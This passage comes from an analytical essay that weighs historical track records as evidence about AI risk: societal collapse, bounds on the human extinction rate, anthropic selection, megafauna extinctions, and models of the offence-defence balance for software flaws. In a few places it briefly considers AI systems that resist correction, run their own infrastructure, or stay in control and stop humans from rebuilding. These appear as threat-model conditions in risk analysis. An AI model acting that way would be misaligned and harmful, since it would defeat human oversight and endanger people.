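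Smart is therefore right about the long-run direction. But the index scores each place by whichever society governs it at the time. Turchin and colleagues note that some large falls are "hidden" because a large neighbouring society took over as soon as the local one collapsed. They also found that societies in the Americas were less complex than Eurasian ones at the time of contact, so a region of Mexico could have risen on the index in the sixteenth century while most of its inhabitants died.

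Many of the variables also record only whether something existed. Italy counts as having writing both before and after the fall of Rome, although Devereaux thinks far fewer people could read afterwards. Other studies often use the same data, so they are not fully independent evidence. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a 2026 scoping review, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity and cultural evolution, six of which used Seshat.

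### Do populations learn from disaster?

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, asked whether people who suffer repeated setbacks become better at surviving them. They used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, as a rough index of population, since more dated remains from a period suggest that more people lived there then. They fitted a growth curve to each region and counted a downturn whenever the index fell significantly below the curve. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

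They scored each downturn in two ways. If $b$ is the index at the start, $x$ its lowest point and $e$ its value at the end, then

$$\text{resistance}=1-\frac{2|b-x|}{|b|+|b-x|},\qquad \text{resilience}=\frac{2|b-x|}{|b-x|+|b-e|}-1.$$

A population that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end has a resistance of 0.43 and a resilience of 0.6. A resistance of 1 would mean the population did not fall, and a resilience of 1 would mean it recovered fully.

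Only about a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half, and the median resilience was 0.64. Even so, 86% ended with the index still below its starting level. Populations with more frequent downturns scored better on both resistance and resilience, with frequency accounting for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors passed on what they had learned about their land and strengthened their ties with neighbours.

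Part of this result may come from how the researchers defined frequency. They divided a downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's own length. A region's tenth downturn has a frequency of 100 per thousand years if it lasted a century, and 500 if it lasted twenty years. Short downturns have less time to become deep, so they would tend to show high frequency and high resistance together even if nobody had learned anything. Populations that died out also left no later downturns to measure, and newcomers who settled an emptied region would look like a recovery.

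If the effect is real, it helps most with dangers that recur. Farmers who have lived through several droughts know which crops to plant in the next one. The peoples of the Americas had long experience of drought but none of smallpox. Small AI accidents might teach people how to prevent larger ones of the same kind, but would prepare them poorly for a system with new capabilities.

### Tainter's theory of collapse

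Tainter's 1988 book describes how growing complexity can leave a society exposed. His argument runs as follows:

1. Societies face problems such as invasions and bad harvests, and they usually solve them by adding complexity, for example more officials, soldiers or canals.
2. Every addition needs energy and labour, year after year.
3. People choose the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition returns less for its cost.
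4. Upkeep takes a growing share of what the society produces, and its reserves shrink.
5. Eventually a shock comes that the society could once have afforded. Taxpayers and provinces see little benefit in supporting the centre, and the society breaks down to a simpler level that costs less.

Suppose that each new layer of administration uses 8 units of grain a year, and that the first layer brings in 20 units, the second 12, the third 6 and the fourth 3. The yearly surplus is 12 units with one layer, 16 with two, 14 with three and 9 with four. A ruler might still add the fourth layer because the society has to respond to an invasion, even if doing so shrinks the surplus. But the society then has little more than half its peak surplus left for the next emergency.

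Rome fits this well. Conquest at first paid for itself in plunder, but later little was left worth conquering. Devereaux puts the central administration at a few hundred senior officials under Augustus, compared with the 35,000 bureaucrats of the fourth century. Constantine tied tenant farmers to the land so that their landlords could pay their taxes. The emperors also debased the silver coinage, from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about 270, which suggests they had run out of reserves. Tainter later added the Byzantine Empire as a case of survival through simplification, because it cut its costs in the seventh century by paying soldiers largely in land.

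There is also plenty of evidence against the theory. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had the same heavy bureaucracy as the western half but lasted longer. Tainter saw collapse as a kind of economising that might leave many people no worse off, but production per person seems to have fallen in the post-Roman West. Devereaux blames civil wars and bad policy for most of the damage, and thinks Roman institutions had made people richer while those institutions worked. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to outsiders and disease, and diminishing returns had little to do with it.

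Hoyer offers a different explanation, based on almost 200 past crises. He finds extreme inequality in nearly every major crisis, with too many members of the elite competing for too few positions. Over half of the crises led to civil war or a major uprising. Almost 40% led to a loss of territory or complete collapse, so most societies in serious trouble neither lost territory nor completely collapsed.

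The hardest problem for the theory is that nobody has directly measured the return on complexity for any ancient society. Tainter also accepts that a new energy source or technology can raise returns again, as coal did. That makes the theory difficult to refute, because a society that keeps growing may have found such a source or technology. AI might raise returns if it greatly reduces the resources needed to solve problems, or it might become another layer of complexity that takes many resources to maintain and that people cannot do without. Both are consistent with the theory, which still implies that growing complexity is weak evidence of safety unless reserves are growing too.

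### Who suffers when a state falls

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who compiled the MOROS dataset, uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies that rest on force and take labour and resources from the people below. He argues that historians have judged collapse by the experience of the elite, who left most of the written records and had the most to lose. For slaves and heavily taxed farmers, the end of a state could be a release. Kemp cites evidence that people became taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses, and argues that empires generally killed more people in their rise than in their fall. He makes an exception for Rome, where many people had come to depend on specialised trade and suffered when it ended.

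Skeletons from the Roman world offer only weak support for his general view, because height is a poor guide to whether people were better off without the state. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* reports that people in the western provinces were shortest while Rome dominated the Mediterranean, and that heights rose sharply after about 400 CE. Devereaux had published older data showing the opposite, and later added a note about a larger 2019 study by Jongman and colleagues that reversed the pattern. Jongman and colleagues attribute the shorter heights under Rome to disease, which spread more easily in crowded cities and along trade routes, and find that diets were improving under Roman rule. Devereaux suspects that burial customs also distort the data, because wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, leaving no bones to measure. Height data also don't show how many people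 died in between.

Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to free anyone. Early farmers could walk away from a failing state and live by foraging, and most subjects of later empires at least grew their own food. In rich countries today, farmers are only a few per cent of the workforce, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere. Some governments also have nuclear weapons, which they might use as order broke down. Kemp thinks single states now rarely stay collapsed, because other states and companies step in. In his view, only a shock to the whole world system could cause a lasting collapse, because nobody outside would be left to help. Tainter reached much the same conclusion in 1988.

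### Could survivors rebuild?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from losing 99% of its people. Survivors would be scattered across many countries, with libraries, domesticated crops and huge amounts of refined metal. They would also know that things like vaccines and electric motors are possible, which their ancestors had to discover. History offers some support for this, because neither farming nor writing seems to have depended on one lucky accident. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that people developed farming independently in about a dozen regions, and Turchin and colleagues note that people invented writing independently in several.

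Rebuilding could be very slow and still succeed. If 80 million survivors increased by 1% a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, they would need about 4,600 years, which is still far less than the million years that would make the collapse unrecoverable.

Societies might not recover from a global collapse. Miners have already taken much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to run on charcoal and water power. Engineering books are of limited use without people who have practised the skills. The Petén stayed nearly empty for a thousand years even though knowledgeable people lived nearby, although after a global collapse people would have many other places to start again. In all four historical cases, some people outside the stricken area kept their institutions, so we can't tell from them whether societies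 would recover if the collapse were global.

Recovery also requires the cause to go away. Plague epidemics ended, and the invaders of the Roman West settled down and adopted the local religion. In the Americas the newcomers stayed in power, and Kemp argues that their violent rule kept Indigenous numbers low for centuries after the first epidemics. The cause of an AI disaster might pass, as a plague does, for example if someone used AI to design a pathogen or if software failures brought down power grids. Preserved knowledge and scattered survivors would then help recovery a great deal, but they would help much less if an AI system remained in control and had reason to prevent people from rebuilding.

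## What the survival of the human species shows

States and whole societies have ended many times, but *Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, volcanic eruptions and epidemics for at least 200,000 years, several hundred times as long as the average state lasts. This is the longest record available to support the track-record premise. It puts a firm limit on how great the dangers our ancestors faced could have been, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger from AI.

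### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to work out how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. The survival record covers unknown hazards as well as known ones, whereas adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and other listed hazards may leave out something nobody has thought of.

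They assumed a constant extinction rate $\mu$, so the probability of lasting at least $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$, as it was for states with a constant hazard. With $t$ fixed at the age of humanity, this expression is the likelihood of $\mu$, meaning how probable the record would be if $\mu$ were the true rate. A rate close to zero has a likelihood of almost 1. To find the rate with a likelihood of one in ten, set $e^{-\mu t}=0.1$, which gives

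$$\mu=\frac{\ln 10}{t}\approx\frac{2.3}{200{,}000}\approx 1.15\times10^{-5},$$

or 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, 200,000 years of survival would have needed luck of less than one in ten. If we demand a likelihood of one in a million instead, the numerator becomes $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ and the limit is about 1 in 14,000 a year. (The $3/n$ rule used earlier for the endings of states is nearly the same calculation with a standard of one in twenty, since $\ln 20\approx 3$.)

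The 200,000 years come from fossils found in Ethiopia. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated the calculation with older starting points:

| Starting point | Years survived | Higher yearly risks are unlikely (1 in 10) | Higher yearly risks are almost impossible (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
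| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest of the one-in-ten limits, 1 in 87,000 a year, comes to only about 1 in 870 per century.

The last row covers the genus *Homo*, which survived those 2 million years through other species even though *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out. A disaster that killed one human species but spared another counts as a survival in that row, but today there is only one human species. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or 1 in 560,000 for any one species. That rate is well below the 200,000-year limits but slightly above the one-in-ten limit for the genus.

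They also checked the limits against known hazards. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. If each of them killed everyone, the 1-in-87,000 limit would be wrong. But archaeologists found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the last 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

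### Does our own existence bias the record?

Some researchers think the observation selection effect makes it unsafe to infer our risk of extinction from our survival so far, because a species that had died out could not calculate its survival rate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) give an extreme example in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if disasters sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, everyone able to ask about the risk would be living on a planet that had been lucky so far.

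Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the size of the error. In their model a giant eruption happens in a given period with probability $P$, and humans survive it with probability $Q$. Among the worlds that still have people afterwards, the share that had an eruption is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$ this is 1/11. The survivors would find an eruption in one period out of eleven when the true chance was one in two, so their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can give us no confidence about events certain to kill everyone. They call the region of histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". The bias mainly affects hazards whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth, such as craters, and matters less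 where astronomers can count the asteroids directly.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation is backwards. It gives the frequency of eruptions that survivors should expect if they know $P$, but real survivors know the frequency and want to find $P$. They also know that their world has lasted a long time, and few worlds with a high $P$ last that long.

Some made-up numbers show how the two effects cancel. Suppose a world has lasted 22 periods with two eruptions, neither of them fatal. The probability of that record is proportional to

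$$P^2(1-P)^{20}\,Q^2.$$

The factor $Q^2$ is the same for every value of $P$, so it cancels when we compare two values. The rest is the formula for a coin that has landed heads twice in 22 tosses. Its value is about 5,000 times higher at $P=1/11$ than at $P=1/2$, so the observed frequency is a good guide after all.

Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can see that Earth has survived for a long time and infer that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack could not have observed a fatal eruption, but he has the same evidence about Earth, and he learns nothing about volcanoes from finding out that he is Jack and not Jill, so he can infer the same thing. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will ever be. He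 admits that this is controversial among philosophers who work on these problems.

The limit on human extinction hardly depends on who is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest, this happens by chance at a constant rate. However slow that rate is, the one-in-ten limit only loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that reach that stage must do so early, before something kills them. They would therefore look back on a much shorter history than ours.

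Two of the other models, one in which the chance rises with time and one in which several steps have to happen in order, give similar results unless it is almost impossible for scientists to appear early. The fourth model rules this out by requiring a fixed time $\tau$ before anyone can study the past. The likelihood is then $e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$, and if $\tau$ is close to 200,000 years the record carries no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is unrealistic because human development did not follow a set timetable. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

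Thomas thinks they conceded too much even here. If humans needed $\tau$ years to become scientists, their survival through those years is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once he includes this evidence, the likelihood is $e^{-\mu t}$ times a factor that does not depend on $\mu$, so he recovers the original limits.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date of Earth's formation as evidence instead of our survival. If sterilising disasters were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. That limit applies only to events that permanently sterilise a planet, not to a disaster that killed humans and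 left other life alive.

Observation selection effects therefore weaken the evidence from human survival less than they first seem to. People who fear AI have a better objection to that evidence.

### Dangers our ancestors did not face

The limits hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the past 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. They think the risks humans have created are probably larger than the natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his lower figure would mean an extinction risk that year of 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1-in-14,000 limit.

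The Neanderthals show how badly a long survival record can mislead when a new danger arrives. Their lineage had been separate from ours for about 540,000 years when modern humans spread through Europe some 45,000 years ago. Applied to that record, the method above would have made a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 235,000 seem unlikely. That yearly risk is equivalent to about a 2% chance of dying out in the next 5,000 years. Neanderthals were gone roughly 5,000 years later, although many people today carry some of their DNA. The calculation would have been correct, but it would have relied on a record from before the new danger existed.

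We can apply the same formula to newer dangers, though this is a rough extension of the method and not a result that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues published. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Dividing 2.3 by 81 gives 0.028, so at the one-in-ten standard the record makes only rates above about 2.8% a year unlikely. At 2.8% a year, the chance of extinction within a century would be 94%. A rate of 1% a year, which most people would find terrifying, has a likelihood of 0.44, so it remains quite compatible with the record.

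Human survival so far is almost no evidence about the risk from AI. Agents that can carry out long tasks on a computer without help have existed for only two or three years, depending on the definition. Two years of survival count against only a yearly chance of extinction above 68%, and three years against only one above 54%. Even these figures overstate what the record shows, because they assume a constant risk, whereas AI systems are changing quickly. The short record is not evidence that the risk is high either, since it is also compatible with a risk of zero. People who think AI is dangerous still have to give other reasons.

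The record may also be a poor guide to old dangers if modern society is more fragile than the societies that survived them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) quotes the 1-in-870,000 figure along with the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that it ignores how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A severe solar storm would have done little to Stone Age foragers beyond lighting up the sky, but today it could bring down power grids on which billions of people depend. Modern technology also protects us, since we can now spot large asteroids and make vaccines, so we could be either more or less vulnerable overall.

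Baum's point applies more strongly to collapse than to extinction. Humans have gone 200,000 years without extinction, but industrial society is only about 200 years old, and the years before it existed are no evidence of how durable it is. Applied to 200 years, the same formula makes only a collapse rate above roughly 1.2% a year unlikely.

### Life as a whole

If the human record is too short or too different to settle the matter, we can use a larger reference class instead. Smart appeals to the whole history of life, which includes mass extinctions. In 1982 the palaeontologists Jack Sepkoski and David Raup identified five in the last 500 million years, mostly from the fossils of marine invertebrates, according to Mani et al. (2023) in *The Era of Global Risk*. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that each removed more than 75% of species. Enormous lava flows probably played a significant part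 in three of the five, including the most recent, 66 million years ago, whose leading suspected cause is an asteroid ten kilometres across.

Life recovered every time, but over 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct. That figure is more relevant than the survival of life because the question about AI concerns a species.

That figure is still easy to overinterpret. Mass extinctions happen only about once every 30 million years, even counting 13 smaller ones along with the big five. Many species died out between them, through slow environmental change or competition with their neighbours. At the highest mammal rate given above, a species has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of dying out in a given century. The risk for humans is probably lower, because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. The fate of past species therefore gives no reason to expect human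 extinction soon, unless something unusual is about to happen.

### Species that met *Homo sapiens*

Something unusual did happen to large animals over the last 50,000 years or so. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived, among them three elephants, four rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus. Altogether, 134 species of land mammal weighing at least 100 kg disappeared. The losses varied greatly between continents:

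| Region | What disappeared | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Moderate losses, including an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog | Over a long period, with earlier losses before *Homo sapiens* existed |
| Southern Asia | Moderate losses, including an elephant, a hippopotamus and a giant tapir | Different times between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago |
| Northern Eurasia | Heavier losses, including woolly mammoths, woolly rhinoceroses and giant deer | Different times between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago |
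| North and South America | Every relative of the elephant, every ground sloth, every horse and all but two members of the camel family | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Australia | Every land species of 50 kg or more | Mainly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |

Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia were all alive 100,000 years ago, and all of these other human species have since died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction.

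Researchers have long debated whether people or the climate killed the large animals. Those who favour climate point to bursts of rapid warming during the last ice age and to long dry spells in Australia. Some animal populations clearly did shrink or move as conditions changed. Svenning and colleagues object that earlier ice ages had equally severe climate swings without wiping out large animals across whole continents. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America through 16 million years of changing climate before they died out there.

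The geography of the extinctions also favours a human cause. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* compared regions and found the worst losses where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Losses were smallest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate but very different losses. Eurasia was the only region where the study found a sign that climate mattered. For Australia, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 dated fossils and found no link between the extinctions and how dry or variable the climate was.

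*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 surviving species of large animals and found that 91% had also declined. Human expansion explained the pattern better than climate did. Most researchers now accept that people played at least some part in these losses, though they still disagree about how much climate contributed.

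The process could be slow. The Australian study estimated that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Hunters who killed slightly more animals each year than were born could wipe out a slow-breeding species without planning to or noticing a decline in their lifetimes.

### Which class fits AI?

The worried forecasters described earlier understandably started from these lost mammals, since the class contains the only creatures that have met something much more intelligent than themselves. But *Homo sapiens* is the suspected killer of all 46 lost species of the largest plant-eaters, so their extinctions are not independent tests of what greater intelligence does. The separate continents provide some repetition, although the hunters on all of them were people with much the same needs.

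The extinction rate also depends on which species one counts. It is very high for very large mammals that met humans, as more than 80% of the largest plant-eaters disappeared. It is low for all species that met humans, because very few mammals under 10 kg disappeared and plants and insects mostly survived. Humans share traits with both large and small mammals, since they breed slowly, as elephants do, but are as widespread and adaptable as rats.

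The best reason for choosing a reference class is that its members share with AI whatever caused the outcome. Humans could wipe out mammoths because they hunted them or took over their land, and did not need them to survive. AI systems today run on chips and electricity that people supply, and their developers can test, change and replace them. Mammoths had no such control over humans, so the comparison is loose as long as that difference lasts. It would become much closer if AI systems could maintain their own power supply and factories, pursued goals that competed with ours and resisted correction. Evidence on those three points would do more to justify the class than further fossil evidence.

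If the main danger is instead that people will use AI to start an epidemic or break infrastructure, the record of natural shocks and past collapses is the better starting point, adjusted for an attacker who chooses the worst moment. The history of life as a whole is the right reference class only for asking whether complex systems of some kind will continue, with or without us.

A few large animals became far more numerous after meeting humans. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but its domesticated descendants number more than a billion because people found them useful. Smart uses domestication as a model of how people will select safe AI. In the comparison with lost species, humans are instead in the animals' position, and something more capable would keep or discard them. Measured by survival alone, cattle are a success, although they no longer control where they live,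 whether they breed or when they die.

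## Mathematical models of attack and defence

Human survival so far is weak evidence about the danger from AI, so the optimistic argument depends heavily on its premise about defence. If defences reliably improve along with attacks, they could protect people even from a new kind of danger. Smart supports this premise with an analogy to the immune system. Mathematical models allow a more exact test, because they can show when extra effort on both sides helps the defender and when it helps the attacker.

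### Contest success functions

A contest success function gives the result an attacker can expect from the efforts of both sides. If $A$ is the attacker's investment, $D$ the defender's and $S$ a measure of the attacker's success, then

$$E[S]=F(A,D).$$

Success might mean square kilometres captured, computers broken into, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Investment might mean money, soldiers or hours of work.

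Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used these functions to study what happens when both sides invest more. The offence–defence balance may change as investment grows, though earlier writers had often treated it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend \$3 million to beat a defender who has spent \$1 million, a fixed ratio of 3:1 implies that \$6 million would be just enough to beat \$2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because attackers can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

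Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the balance vary with the level of investment. They call it offensive scaling if the attacker does better when both sides' investments grow in proportion, and defensive scaling if the attacker does worse. Equal growth can help either side, depending on where both start, so it is not enough to keep people safe. This is a weakness in the defence premise, which people usually state as the claim that defence grows at least as fast as attack.

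### Gaps in a front line

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, a border has $N$ points where the attacker might strike. The defender can't predict which, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker chooses a few points and packs each with as many troops as can usefully fight there, $M$. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses $B$ troops for each defender it has to overcome. If $A_i$ is the attacking force at point $i$, the force that breaks through is

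$$E[S]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{0,\;A_i-B\min(M,\,D/N)\}.$$

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points, with $B=2$ and $M=1$. Suppose each side has two units of troops. The attacker fills two points with one unit each. The defender has 0.2 units at each point, which stops 0.4 of the attackers, so 0.6 gets through at each point and 1.2 in total. The same sum for other sizes of army gives:

| Units on each side | Units that break through |
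|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Doubling both armies from one unit to two helps the attacker, but doubling them again to four helps the defender. With five units, the defender can put half a unit everywhere, which is enough to stop the densest attack the ground allows. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that in an older and much more detailed military model, with several dozen parameters, the attacker's advantage also rises and then falls as both armies grow.

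### A hundred software flaws

Their other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Attackers gain one whenever they find a flaw that the defender has missed. If the software has $N$ flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, attackers can expect to hold

$$E[S]=\min\{N,A\}\times\frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}.$$

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The chance that attackers find a flaw and the defender misses it is $p(1-p)$, so attackers hold $100\,p(1-p)$ usable flaws on average. The table also gives the chance that they hold at least one, which is $1-(1-p(1-p))^{100}$, and the chance that they hold at least four.

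| Chance $p$ that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 99.99% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.99% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% | under 0.001% |

The average rises and falls as it did for the invasion. This pattern reconciles two opinions. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. He is right when $p$ is low, since a defender who finds ten of the 100 flaws removes only about one of the ten that attackers know. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that automated tools will eventually find and fix every flaw in a program, which would raise $p$ to 1 and leave attackers no flaws to exploit.

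Even near the bottom of the table, where attackers have few usable flaws on average, they are still likely to have at least one. When each side finds 90% of the flaws, attackers have an average of 9 usable flaws instead of 25, but the chance that they have at least one is still above 99.9%. When each side finds 99%, that chance is about 63%, and both sides would have to find 99.99% for it to fall below 1%. The defence can therefore do well on average and still fail where one successful attack is enough. A bank can tolerate occasional fraud, so it cares mainly about the average, whereas people worried about extinction care about the chance that a single attack succeeds.

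Attacks often need more than one flaw, though. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four Windows zero-days. If an attack needs any four flaws, the chance that it is possible drops from 98% when attackers and defenders each find 90% of the flaws to 2% when each side finds 99%. Layers of protection that force attackers to succeed several times can therefore make an attack unlikely when defenders do well on average. The model is more reassuring about AI if a catastrophe would take many successes rather than one.

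### Why the same pattern appears twice

Garfinkel and Dafoe trace both results to what they call defensive saturation. At low levels of effort each side covers only part of the ground, so attackers can find places that the defender has left open. As effort grows, the defender eventually covers everything. They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there.
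- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that enough investment can cover everything. Suppose a ship's crew fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 missiles produce 25, even though the crew fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Firing far more interceptors at each missile wouldn't solve the problem, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Swarms of small defensive drones might do better, since they could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers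 in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call that outcome plausible but far from certain.

These models cover only growth in what attackers and defenders can already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguish this growth from the arrival of a new form of force. They think the biggest effect of AI might come from a new form that nobody has foreseen, which a model of scaling could not predict.

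### What the favourable result needs

The software example ends well for the defender only under several assumptions, including equal access to the technology. If attackers find a share $q$ of the flaws and the defender finds $p$, attackers can exploit $100\,q(1-p)$ flaws. That is 9 flaws if both sides find 90%, but 45 if the defender finds only 50%. If the defender finds 90% and attackers find 50%, it is 5, so giving defenders the best tools first is valuable. A lead may be worth less outside software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

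Equal access can also help the defender in a way the example leaves out. If both sides use the same AI tool, they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case where they find exactly the same ones, a defender who runs the tool and fixes the flaws before an attack leaves attackers with none to exploit, however much effort they spend.

The number of weak points must also stay limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, but programmers write new code all the time. Suppose software starts with 100 flaws, and AI raises the share that each side finds from 50% to 90%. If AI also lets companies write ten times as much software with the same rate of flaws, attackers end up with 90 unpatched flaws instead of 25. They hold more than before if the amount of software grows more than 2.8-fold. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*,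 add that even bug fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes an example in which AI quadruples both the rate at which flaws arrive and the speed of attacks. The defence keeps the same resources, and both the backlog of flaws and the number of exploits increase.

A third requirement is the prompt deployment of fixes. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. If users have installed only a share $f$ of the fixes when attackers strike, attackers hold $100\,p(1-fp)$ usable flaws:

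| Chance $p$ that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | 90% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 |

When users have installed only half of the fixes, attackers gain from every increase in $p$, and the phase that favours the defence never arrives. A modest delay is enough to cause this. If users install fixes at a constant rate and take 30 days on average, half are in place after about 21 days. If attackers strike sooner than that, the defence does as badly as in the right-hand column, or worse. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Software is still one of the easier things to fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) contrasts software patches, which developers can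 often distribute automatically, with physical master-key systems, where somebody would have to replace the locks in each building.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model these delays in more detail. In their model, a flaw waits for the defender to discover it and then joins a queue for patching. Meanwhile it attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, and each one leaves after exploiting it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

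$$\lambda-\theta<\min(\delta,\;\mu-\gamma).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which each attacker attracts others and $\theta$ is the rate at which each exploits the flaw and leaves, so the attacking crowd grows at rate $\lambda-\theta$. The defender discovers flaws at rate $\delta$ and patches them at rate $\mu$, but new flaws arrive at rate $\gamma$, so the effective patching rate is $\mu-\gamma$. The slower of discovery and patching sets the limit, so speeding up the faster one does not change it.

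In Cosandal and colleagues' example, the rates are 0.15 for crowd growth, 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for effective patching. The condition holds, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. They then suppose that AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. The patching rate rises to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50, but crowd growth rises to 0.55, which is faster than discovery. The average number of exploits becomes unbounded, because a few flaws stay undiscovered long enough for huge crowds to gather. Real crowds cannot grow forever, and in an alternative version of the model, where attackers' interest fades, the average stays finite.

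The result also depends on what AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold $\theta$ and $\gamma$ fixed to isolate the other effects. If $\theta$ doubles as well, attackers exploit the flaw and leave twice as fast, and the average given by their formula falls to about 7. If every rate in the model doubles, the average stays at 34, because the same events happen in half the time. The example therefore shows that equal improvement on both sides doesn't necessarily preserve security, but it doesn't establish that AI will make things worse.

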